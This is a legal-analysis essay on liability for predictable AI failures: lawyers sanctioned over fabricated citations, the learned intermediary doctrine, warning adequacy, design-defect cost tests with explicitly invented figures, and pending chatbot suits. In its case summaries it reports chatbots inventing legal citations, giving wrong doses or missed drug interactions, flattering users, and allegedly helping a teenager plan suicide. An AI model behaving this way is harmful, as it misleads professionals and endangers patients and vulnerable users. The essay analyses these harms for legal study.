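The mechanism behind fabrication adds little to this argument, because a lawyer has to check every citation whether fabrication is deterministic or random. The theory does give lawyers a reason to stay careful after several good pages, but bar authorities were already telling them to check everything. The lawyer's duty depends on knowing that fabrication happens, and lawyers have known that since 2023.

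### *Fletcher v. Experian*

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has bluntly rejected surprise at AI errors as an excuse. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a lawyer appealed a sanction for failing to investigate a client's claim before suing. His colleague Heather Hersh signed a reply brief in which the court found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) ordered Hersh to pay $2,500 and wrote that if ignorance of the risks of unverified AI drafting had ever been an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so".

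Hersh had not pleaded ignorance. She first blamed publicly available copies of the cases, and when the court asked her about AI, she admitted using it but said it had only helped to organise her arguments. The court did not believe her and indicated that she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more honest. Elrod's remark was therefore not necessary to the decision, but lawyers in the Fifth Circuit would be unwise to ignore it.

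Citing an OpenAI article on why language models hallucinate, Elrod also explained that fabrication has no end in sight because it arises from the training and structure of AI programs. A developer's own account of the fault thus became part of the reason for holding users to their duty. Nobody in the case had reason to ask what a developer should do about the fault, because the court was disciplining a lawyer under its appellate rules and inherent powers.

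Other appeals courts have ruled similarly. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained seven citations that ChatGPT had invented. She said she had not meant to mislead anyone, but the court judged her conduct objectively rather than by whether she had acted in bad faith, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*. Under an objective test, it does not matter whether the errors surprised the lawyer.

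### What doctors owe when they use AI

A doctor has to give the care that a competent doctor in the same specialty would give. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2024), in the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law*, applied this standard to a doctor who follows an AI recommendation that departs from accepted practice. If the recommendation is wrong and the patient is injured, the doctor is probably liable. A doctor who ignores the AI and gives the standard treatment is usually not liable, even if the AI was right. They concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. No court had directly decided the liability question when they wrote.

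Jurors may be more lenient than this. In an experiment described by Price and colleagues, about 2,000 lay people judged such cases and typically thought the doctor should not be liable for following the AI, even when the patient was harmed. Doctors seem less lenient. In *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, an interview study in Singapore about antibiotic prescribing, 22 participants (73%) placed liability on the doctor who makes the final decision.

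All of this shows that professionals have a duty, but not that the developer lacks one. Showing that would require a rule that lets a maker rely on a professional to protect the person at risk. American law has such a rule for drugs and medical devices.

### The learned intermediary doctrine

The name comes from *Sterling Drug, Inc., a Corp. v. Maxine F. Cornish* (1967), an Eighth Circuit case that the drug maker lost. Lawyers usually cite it as a 1966 decision. Maxine Cornish took Aralen, Sterling's brand of chloroquine, every day for about four years from November 1958. The drug destroys cells in the retina in a small percentage of patients, and it permanently damaged Cornish's sight.

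Sterling argued that it had no duty to warn about a side effect that only a few unusually sensitive people would suffer. Some courts had accepted this argument for over-the-counter products. Buyers would rarely know that they were allergic to an ingredient, so a warning on the packet would not help them. The Eighth Circuit held that a prescription drug is different because the patient's doctor is a "learned intermediary" between the patient and the maker. A doctor who knows about the side effect and its symptoms has an excellent chance of preventing the injury, so the doctor's presence was a reason to require a warning.

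Nobody could tell in advance which patients would lose their sight, but Sterling still had to warn because the jury could find that it knew some would. By the same reasoning, a developer would have to warn if it knew that a model makes a particular dangerous error in some small share of cases, even without full mechanistic predictability.

Later courts made the doctrine mainly a defence for manufacturers. It now works as follows:

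1. A maker normally has to warn the people who use its product about risks that it knows of or should know of.
2. If the product is a prescription drug or device, the maker can meet this duty by warning the prescribing doctor.
3. The doctor weighs the risk for the particular patient and decides what to tell them. The law of malpractice and informed consent enforces this part.
4. If the warning to the doctor was adequate, the patient cannot sue the maker for failing to warn. If it was inadequate, the patient can.

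Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* sets out the three reasons lawyers usually give for the doctrine: doctors have the specialised knowledge to evaluate a drug's risks and benefits, they deal with patients directly, and they are in the best position to tailor advice to the patient.

Section 6(d) of the product liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998) gives the standard modern wording. A drug or device is not reasonably safe if the maker fails to give reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks to health-care providers "who are in a position to reduce the risks of harm". The second half of the rule, which matters a good deal for AI, requires the maker to warn the patient instead when it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position.

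Every state has adopted the doctrine in some form, according to a 2022 Washington decision cited in *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era* (Duffourc and Gerke, 2024). The doctrine also applies to negligence claims, as the defence lawyer who blogs as Bexis points out, citing another volume of the same Restatement.

### When the doctrine does not protect the maker

The doctrine's most important limit is that it does not protect a maker whose warning was inadequate. Sterling argued that Cornish's doctors were careless in not keeping up with the medical literature. The court replied that a maker which had not made reasonable efforts to warn was liable "regardless of anything the doctors may or may not have done". A developer that kept quiet about the dosing fault could not use the doctrine to blame the doctor for not looking up the dose.

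A maker can also undo its own warning by overpromoting the product. In *Love v. Wolf* (1964), a case about an antibiotic with a rare but deadly side effect, a California appeals court accepted that a company's sales efforts could lead doctors to disregard the printed warning. A developer that puts a caution under every answer while advertising near-expert medical accuracy could face the same argument.

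Advertising directly to patients is a more disputed exception. In 1999 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the doctrine "does not apply to the direct marketing of drugs". As FindLaw's *The Intersection of Madison Avenue and the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* explains, this broke with earlier federal decisions in Texas, and few courts have followed New Jersey since. The reasoning is that a company that persuades patients to ask for a product by name cannot plausibly claim to deal only with doctors, and it is easy to apply to chatbots.

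Courts have also refused to apply the doctrine when no doctor exercises any judgment. Glynn Davis contracted polio after taking a polio vaccine at a mass immunisation clinic. Although the vaccine was legally a prescription drug, the clinic gave it to everyone who came, and no doctor considered whether it suited each person. Judge Merrill (1968) therefore held in *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* that the maker had to make sure a warning reached the people taking the vaccine.

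### Users who should already know

The sophisticated-user rule frees a maker from warning people about dangers they should already know from their training. Under an older Restatement, a supplier has to warn only if it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), where a certified air-conditioning technician said that toxic gas from heated refrigerant had damaged his lungs. The court held that the maker did not have to warn him, whether or not he personally knew about the gas, because trained technicians could reasonably be expected to know about it.

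This rule fits the lawyers' cases well. If a lawyer sued a developer over the cost of a sanction, the developer would answer that every lawyer should know by now that chatbots invent cases, and *Fletcher* would be a good authority for that.

The dosing error is a harder case for the rule. The technicians were expected to know about a particular gas from a particular source. Doctors know that chatbots make mistakes, but their medical training would not teach them that this chatbot confuses these two drugs. The rule also concerns the user's own injury, while a dosing error injures a patient. When someone other than the user is injured, California has a related rule that lets a supplier rely on a sophisticated intermediary to pass on warnings. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the state's supreme court limited that rule to suppliers that actually and reasonably relied on the intermediary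 to pass them on. It would be difficult for a developer to reasonably rely on a doctor to warn patients about an error the doctor had never heard of.

### Is "AI can make mistakes" an adequate warning?

Most chatbots carry a notice like "AI can make mistakes", and the terms for clinical tools go further. In *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026), a physician quotes typical clauses, including "Not a substitute for professional clinical judgment" and "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions". These clauses assign responsibility but don't describe when the tool fails, and they don't bind a patient who never agreed to them. Some companies accept liability themselves. Price and colleagues mention that Digital Diagnostics does so for injuries from its system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease and carries malpractice insurance for it.

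The chloroquine cases suggest that courts expect a warning to be useful and timely. In *Cornish*, a useful warning had to tell doctors that the side effect existed and what symptoms to watch for. The first article on the eye damage appeared in October 1959, but Sterling did not write to all doctors about it until January 1963, after Cornish had stopped taking the drug. The company said that the link had not been firmly established earlier and that clearing the letter with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took time. The court left the jury to decide whether the warning came soon enough.

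The warning must also reach its audience. Sterling had revised its product card in June 1960, but the jury could find that doctors did not regularly read these cards. In a later suit over the same drug, *Sterling Drug Inc. v. Yarrow*, Judge Becker (1969) upheld a finding that the company should have had its sales representatives warn doctors in person, since that was its most effective way to reach them. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a warning on the screen where the answer appears.

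A maker has to disclose more as it learns more. Duffourc and Gerke explain that makers of medical AI must keep reviewing research, reports of adverse reactions and other data after release to check that their warnings are still sufficient. An interpretability finding by the developer's own staff would clearly be part of the information to review. A general notice may have been adequate when the developer knew only that its model sometimes erred, but it may have become inadequate once the researchers identified the two drugs.

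A reasonable argument for leaving the duty with the user is that a general-purpose model can be wrong about almost anything, and nobody would read a list of every known weakness. Doctors already see more alerts than they can attend to. A plaintiff also normally has to show that a better warning would have changed what the doctor did.

The two main examples in this debate differ on that last requirement. Even if OpenAI had been able to tell lawyers exactly which prompts lead to invented cases, a careful lawyer would still have had to check every citation, so the extra detail would have changed little. For the dosing error, knowing the names of the two drugs changes a great deal, because a doctor can easily look up two particular drugs every time but cannot doubt every sentence from a clinical tool and still get any use from it.

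James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, who drafted the product liability Restatement, have proposed requiring plaintiffs in warning cases to offer a "reasonable alternative warning", according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. This would make many warning claims harder to bring. In the dosing case, though, the plaintiff could take the alternative warning from the developer's research: "This version may confuse these two drugs. Check the maximum dose of either before prescribing."

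### The dosing error with a doctor

In *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, health-law scholars Etkin and Joralemon (2026) distinguish AI that works behind a clinician from AI that advises patients directly. The two versions of the dosing example differ in the same way.

When patients receive an AI's advice through a clinician, Etkin and Joralemon think the learned intermediary doctrine may still protect the developer from failure-to-warn claims. Suppose a chatbot confuses a drug whose maximum daily dose is 10 mg with one whose maximum is 40 mg, and gives 40 mg for the first. Their position is most persuasive if the developer had told the hospital and its doctors about this confusion and the doctor prescribed 40 mg without checking. The doctor knew about the risk and could easily have checked the dose, so the patient would have a strong malpractice claim against the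 doctor but a weak failure-to-warn claim against the developer.

If the developer had published only a general notice, the doctor might still be negligent, since a 40 mg dose of a drug with a 10 mg limit may look wrong to anyone who prescribes it often. But the developer would have withheld the one fact that would have made the danger easy to avoid, and under *Cornish* the doctor's carelessness would not excuse the developer.

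Warning the doctors may not be enough. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), which Duffourc and Gerke discuss, the maker of a surgical robot had warned the surgeons who used it. The Washington Supreme Court held that it also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot, because a doctor is not an intermediary between the maker and the hospital. A hospital that knew about the dosing fault could switch off dosing answers for those two drugs for all its doctors, which no single doctor could do.

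A more technical warning could be worse than useless. Doctors could do nothing with an accurate warning that the model fails when a certain internal signal is high. The developer would have to turn its knowledge into something a doctor can observe, either by naming the drugs or by flagging an answer when the signal is high.

### The dosing error without a doctor

Etkin and Joralemon give a real example of AI advising patients directly. In a study of medication questions, ChatGPT reported no interaction between Paxlovid, a Covid-19 treatment, and verapamil, a heart drug. One component of Paxlovid slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, which can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure. A prescriber would be expected to recognise the danger, but a patient at home probably would not.

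When no clinician stands between the maker and the patient, the reason for protecting the maker disappears. Etkin and Joralemon write that courts have consistently held that the duty then runs directly to the patient. They consider it unsettled whether negligence, strict product liability or something else will govern the claim. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) points out that the malpractice standards used for doctors do not apply to unlicensed algorithms, and that no court has yet defined a reasonable AI system.

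The duty to warn extends to misuse that the maker can reasonably foresee, as Duffourc and Gerke note. A developer might point to terms that tell people not to use its chatbot for medical decisions, but this use is very easy to foresee. Etkin and Joralemon cite a 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information, and nearly a third of those had changed their medication because of its answers. In a 2026 poll, about one in three adults had consulted a chatbot about health in the past year.

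Etkin and Joralemon's main proposal puts a new duty on doctors, including those who never use AI. If it is foreseeable that patients take medical advice from chatbots, a reasonably careful doctor may have to ask about it. Doctors in accredited American hospitals already have to ask what medicines and supplements a patient takes. That question would identify a patient who is taking 40 mg of a drug on a chatbot's advice, but not one who has quietly stopped a prescribed drug or plans to start another. Etkin and Joralemon therefore recommend that intake include a short question about chatbots, and that doctors record their reasons for accepting or rejecting any AI advice.

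They base this on ordinary malpractice law and present it as a direction the standard of care may take, without a decided case to support it. It would take little effort and might well prevent some injuries. But it does not help someone who asks a chatbot on a Sunday night and takes the dose before seeing anyone. No informed professional is involved who could carry the duty, and treating the patient as the informed user stretches the idea very far.

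### Doctors who cannot judge the risk

Even where a doctor is involved, some scholars doubt that the doctor can do what the doctrine expects. In *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, Tschider (2025) argues that if courts rely on physicians' expertise and the FDA's review of devices, more injured patients will go without compensation. In *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future*, Schweikart (2021) raised the related problem of proof, that it may be impossible to show whether an AI's reasoning was sound if nobody can reconstruct it.

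The FDA's rules strengthen this objection. Duffourc and Gerke explain that software that helps with diagnosis or treatment is likely to count as a medical device if the doctor cannot independently review the basis for its output. Many tools that give transparent recommendations fall outside the definition. So the AI products that most clearly count as medical devices, the category courts built the doctrine for, are those whose reasoning doctors cannot examine.

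Defenders of the position can reasonably reply that a doctor does not need to understand how chloroquine damages the retina to watch for the damage, or understand a language model to look up a dose. The doctor only needs to be able to check the result. This answer works for the dosing error, but much less well when the AI reads a scan for signs that the doctor cannot see. *Cornish* itself relied on an injury that developed slowly enough for a doctor to notice. Where the doctor cannot check the result, the second half of section 6(d) applies by its own wording, and the maker has to warn the patient.

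The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, warned in 2026 that UK doctors could become a "liability sink" for AI errors, as eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports. One of the Society's examples is an AI tool that recommends too high a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. The Society wants the law to treat AI tools as products, so that patients could more easily claim against the developer.

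The doctrine also covers only warnings. Telling every doctor about the dosing fault does not show that the developer was right to leave it in the model. Section 6(c) of the Restatement has a separate, lenient design test for prescription products, under which a design is defective only if reasonable providers who knew the risks and benefits would not prescribe the product for any class of patients. A chatbot that confuses two drugs but is reliable about all the others would probably pass. But section 6 applies only to products that can legally be obtained only by prescription, so a chatbot that anyone can open in a browser gets neither the lenient design test nor the protection for warnings given to doctors.

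## The case that a predictable failure is a design defect

Some doctors will miss or forget even a clear warning about the dosing fault, so anyone who considers the fault a design defect will ask why the developer did not remove it.

The argument is that once researchers have traced a failure to its cause inside the model, the developer can try to repair that cause or at least monitor for it. A repair that works at acceptable cost is a reasonable alternative design, and in many American states a product is defective if its maker left such a design out. A warning does not make up for the omission. On this view, the research that makes the failure predictable also supplies the hardest part of an injured patient's proof.

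The legal steps rest on familiar rules, but the technical step is weaker because researchers can know a good deal about a failure without being able to prevent it.

### What a plaintiff has to prove

Under section 2(b) of the product liability Restatement, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the omission made the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers call this the risk-utility test. The jury compares the product as sold with the same product plus the change, and weighs the injuries the change would prevent against the added expense and any loss of convenience or performance. Seat belts, for example, prevent many injuries and barely reduce a car's usefulness. A developer therefore gets little help from pointing out how much good its chatbot does overall, because the jury considers only how much of that good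 the change would sacrifice.

The plaintiff does not have to build the alternative design. An expert can testify that it was practical when the maker sold the product, though what anyone could have known then is a separate dispute.

Interpretability could matter most here, because a lawyer who cannot say what went wrong inside the model will find it hard to say what the developer should have built instead. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) suggests that language models may not fit the usual analysis, because nobody can link a particular output to particular programming. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows at a precise level why a generative AI system chooses certain words or occasionally makes a mistake. If researchers located the mechanism, an expert could testify that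 a certain group of features makes the model swap the two drugs, and that turning them down stops it. Lindsey and colleagues produced roughly this kind of evidence for one sort of fabrication in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from a handful of examples.

Some plaintiffs have pointed to an alternative design without looking inside the model. Matthew and Maria Raine are suing OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help draft a suicide note (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they also allege that OpenAI could already identify and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. If they are right,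 OpenAI was already using the alternative design in the same product.

### Why a warning is not enough

Under comment l to section 2(b), a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of its product must do so, and cannot rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. This is because some users never see a warning, some are not paying attention, and some see it but do not bother to follow it.

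The Texas Supreme Court followed this comment in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, was mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. A label on the tyre warned against this mismatch and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld the finding of a design defect, because the maker could have used a stronger bead (the wire hoop that holds a tyre to its rim), as some competitors already did.

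*Martinez* is hard to reconcile with the view that the duty should stay with the informed user, because the user in that case was a trained professional and the warning was far more specific than "AI can make mistakes". A developer that had told doctors about the confusion between the two drugs could still be held liable for a defective design if it could have prevented the confusion cheaply. The doctor's carelessness might reduce the damages the developer owes, but the design would still be defective.

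### California's two tests

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are in California, where the leading case on design is *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting timber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the machine began to tip. He scrambled out, and a falling piece of timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers to steady it, along with a seat belt and a roll bar. The jury found for the maker, but the California Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had described the law too narrowly. It held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways:

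- Consumer expectations: the product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- Risk-benefit: the design caused the injury, and the maker fails to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had.

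The second is California's version of the risk-utility test. Under the Restatement's version, the patient must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, once the patient shows that the design caused the injury, the developer must justify the design. This helps the patient a great deal when the evidence is inside a model that only the developer can inspect.

A patient at home who asked for one drug's maximum dose and got another's could also invoke the consumer-expectations test. Jurors hardly need an expert to know that a medical chatbot should not do this. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases that jurors can decide from everyday experience, and the developer would argue that a fault in a language model is too technical for that. It would also argue that ordinary people now expect chatbots to make mistakes.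 Public awareness of AI errors therefore hurts the plaintiff under this test, although it helps the plaintiff under risk-utility by making the harm more foreseeable.

States differ on how much the alternative design matters. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court declined to follow the Restatement and kept the consumer-expectations test, so a plaintiff there can offer an alternative design but need not.

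### What a detector is worth

The risk-utility test is easier to follow with numbers. All the figures here are invented.

Suppose people consult the medical chatbot ten million times a year, and it confuses the two drugs once in every million consultations. That makes ten failures a year. If one failure in five injures a patient, there are two injuries, and at $2 million each the expected loss is $4 million a year.

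Until someone finds the mechanism, the developer can prevent these injuries only by withdrawing the chatbot, which would cost its users and the developer $30 million a year in lost benefits. That would not be a reasonable alternative to a $4 million loss. The result is the same in negligence under Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

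Then researchers find the mechanism and build a detector that costs $1 million a year to run. It prevents eight of the ten failures, which saves $3.2 million. On these figures, a developer that leaves the detector out is selling a defective product.

But detectors also raise false alarms. Each one costs, say, $50 in time, because a doctor or pharmacist has to stop and look up a dose that was right. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of consultations, there are 100,000 false alarms a year, costing $5 million. The whole precaution then costs $6 million to save $3.2 million, and the patient's case fails. The detector is worth having only if the false alarm rate is below 0.44%. At 0.1%, for example, false alarms cost $0.5 million a year, which brings the total cost down to $1.5 million.

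| Precaution | Cost per year | Loss avoided per year | Worth adopting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the chatbot | $30 million | $4 million | No |
| Detector, no false alarms | $1 million | $3.2 million | Yes |
| Detector, 1% false alarms | $6 million | $3.2 million | No |
| Detector, 0.1% false alarms | $1.5 million | $3.2 million | Yes |
| Pharmacist checks every answer about the two drugs | $0.5 million | about $4 million | Yes |

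The explanation of the failure is equally good in all three detector rows, but the case depends on the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. A dosing detector that wrongly flagged 10% of consultations, the rate at which Obeso and colleagues' probe flagged genuine names and citations, would cost $50 million a year in false alarms alone, more than withdrawing the chatbot.

Even with the good detector, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about one alarm in 1,250 is real. Doctors will start to click past the warnings after repeated false alarms, so the detector will stop fewer than the 80% of failures it detects. It would work better if it triggered an automatic step, such as a lookup in a dosing table.

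The last row of the table also assumes that one consultation in a thousand concerns either drug. The developer could then pay a pharmacist the same $50 to check each of those 10,000 answers before it goes out. This costs less than the detector and prevents nearly all the failures. The only information it needs from inside the model is the names of the two drugs, which a few complaints from hospitals might have revealed too. A detector that reads the model's internal state is most valuable when nobody can list the dangerous questions in advance, which is usually the case with fabricated citations but not with this dosing error.

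In a real trial, the parties would dispute both the failure rate and the false-alarm rate, and the developer would hold most of the data.

### What the courts have decided so far

The first important American ruling on a chatbot's design came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She alleged that he had become obsessed with its chatbots and told them about his suicidal thoughts. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability did not apply because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good.

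On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025). She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. In July she refused to let the company appeal early. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, though Tech Justice Law, one of the organisations representing Garcia, still listed the case as active on 18 February. If the settlement holds, no appeals court will review Conway's ruling and no jury will decide whether the design was defective.

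*Nazario v. ByteDance*, the New York case about an algorithm's design, is weaker support. Norma Nazario's 15-year-old son died while riding on top of a subway train, and she says TikTok and Instagram steered him towards videos of the stunt. In June 2025, the trial court let her claims continue. A month later, in *Patterson v. Meta*, a New York appeals court dismissed similar claims over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, relying largely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Both cases concern algorithms that choose which human-made posts to show. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer would have more trouble using Section 230, and National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls that defence highly unlikely to succeed.

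The largest group of cases is the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP No. 5431. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordination, and the Raines opposed it. The lawyers who requested it alleged that ChatGPT was defectively designed because it stores intimate details in memory, has human-like mannerisms, tends to flatter and agree with users, and prolongs conversations. They also alleged that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing and failed to warn consumers.

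Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases. He has approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, and that a central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.

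Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself in Connecticut after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was plotting against him. His mother's estate is suing OpenAI in the San Francisco state proceedings, and his own estate is suing in a related federal case before Judge Richard Seeborg. OpenAI asked Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state one. He refused on 13 April 2026, the date given in Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025).

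That ruling was about which court should hear the dispute, but one of its reasons matters for predictable failures. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes Seeborg as writing that failure to warn depends on what the company knew or should have known about the risk. The risk that Soelberg would harm himself may not be the same as the risk that he would attack his mother. If other judges look at knowledge this closely, a patient will have to show more than that the developer knew its chatbot made mistakes. A record showing that the developer knew about these two drugs would help the patient much more.

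In these rulings, the judges considered what the plaintiffs alleged, or where and how the cases should proceed. None of the rulings decided whether a chatbot was defective, and none relied on evidence from inside a model. The allegations mostly concern features that OpenAI chose and that anyone can observe by using the product, such as its memory and flattering tone.

Two newer suits are closer to the dosing example. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), a college student's family alleges that ChatGPT recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, on the day he overdosed. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. An internal explanation of why the model gave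 such advice could help these plaintiffs more than it would help the Raines, because they allege fault in particular answers.

Evidence of that kind would have to come from OpenAI. The *AI Reckoning* article predicts that the main dispute in San Francisco will be over discovery, when each side must hand over documents, and that plaintiffs will seek safety evaluations and records of known risks. It would make sense for them to seek interpretability findings about the model in question as well.

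### Is a chatbot a product at all?

In its San Francisco court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". If the court agrees, the strict product liability claims could fail before anyone considers an alternative design. The argument has some force because people do not buy a copy of ChatGPT, OpenAI changes it constantly, and its answers often resemble advice from a person. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Facebook because it was more like a service than a product.

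Courts increasingly avoid ruling on a platform as a whole. In the federal litigation over social media addiction, the judge considered each challenged feature separately and declined to decide whether the platforms were products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) similarly describes the claims in *Garcia* as being about how the chatbot worked, including its defaults and missing safeguards, rather than what individual messages expressed.

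Losing on this question would also hurt plaintiffs less than it seems. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl threw out the product liability claims but allowed the families to sue for negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a jury in that litigation found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. The patient in the dosing example could also sue for negligence, and the cost calculation would hardly change. The patient would mainly lose *Barker*'s rule that the maker has to justify its design.

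Congress could settle the matter by statute. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, someone other than Durbin, who is retiring, will have to reintroduce it.

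### Wrong doses and wrong books

Developers also argue that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment. Character.AI said that its users had a right to receive that speech. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. She wrote that the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism. In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow also told the court in October 2026 that free speech does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

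This objection is a bigger problem for the dosing example than for the cases now in court. The families in San Francisco can say they are attacking features, not opinions. But a wrong maximum dose is a false statement, and American courts have been reluctant to treat false statements as defective products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people consulted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate wild mushrooms they had picked, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

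The Ninth Circuit allowed for exceptions in *Winter*, however. Other courts had held makers of aeronautical charts liable when pilots relied on wrong information and crashed. The Ninth Circuit accepted those decisions because a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result its maker designed it for might also be a product.

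A medical chatbot that doctors use to look up doses seems closer to the chart. If the developer's researchers have shown that an internal fault makes the model retrieve the wrong drug's limit, the patient's lawyer can argue that a machine malfunctioned and produced the false sentence as a result. Evidence of the wrong answer alone would not support that argument. No court in the cases described here has ruled on it, and a judge could reply that every false sentence from a language model has some internal cause. It still seems the best way to bring a wrong dose within the distinction that Conway drew.

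### Repairs that cause other failures

An engineer can add a roll bar to a loader without changing the engine, but the same internal parts of a language model contribute to many different answers. A change that stops the model confusing two drugs might therefore make it worse at something else. Under the Restatement, an alternative design does not count if it would have prevented the plaintiff's injury but introduced other dangers that are just as great.

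In the dosing example, the detector prevents eight failures a year. If the developer retrained the model instead, and the new version made eight equally dangerous mistakes a year about other drugs, the benefit would be gone, even though the model had become worse in fewer than one answer in a million. To be 95% confident that a new failure is rarer than one in a million, a developer would need about three million test answers without one such failure. That much testing is feasible when a program can check the answers against a dosing table, but not when a doctor has to judge each one.

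This is a good objection to changing the model itself, but it is much weaker against a safeguard outside the model. A filter that holds back answers about the two drugs, or checks them against a published table, leaves the model unchanged. Such a filter would also block some good answers. Obeso and colleagues lost about half of their good answers when they tried to block fabrication in general, but a developer would lose very few with a filter for only two drugs.

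The objection defeats only some claims. A plaintiff who says the developer should have trained a better model will usually struggle to prove that the better model would have been safer overall, but one who can point to a narrow safeguard the developer could have added has a much stronger case.

### Why fabricated citations mostly fall outside

The design-defect argument helps the people in *Mata* least. Product liability covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but generally not purely economic loss, which is money lost without any such injury or damage. A patient who takes the wrong dose can claim lost wages and hospital bills because they follow from a physical injury. Avianca's bill for exposing invented cases, a lawyer's fine and the value of a client's lost claim are all purely economic losses.

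The US Supreme Court explained the rule in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a case about supertankers whose turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court thought contract law should govern such losses, since a commercial buyer can negotiate a warranty or accept a lower price without one. It also worried that makers would otherwise face damages claims with no clear limit.

The first reason applies reasonably well to the lawyer who uses a chatbot, because the lawyer agreed to the chatbot's terms, although few lawyers can negotiate them. It does not apply to Avianca, which had no contract with OpenAI over the research behind its opponent's brief. The second reason applies to both, since one invented case can waste many people's time.

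The rule has a narrow exception. A business that supplies information to guide others is sometimes liable for carelessly giving false information, but usually only to the limited group it meant to guide. A general chatbot has no such group.

The state attorneys general instead base their suits mainly on claims that OpenAI misrepresented its products as safe. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also accuse the company of falsely calling ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". The harms they list include poor tax advice, which causes purely financial loss. A state that sues over what a company told the public does not have to identify a better design, so it could use evidence that OpenAI knew how often ChatGPT fabricates even if nobody had found the cause.

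## The case that developers answer only for what science could reveal

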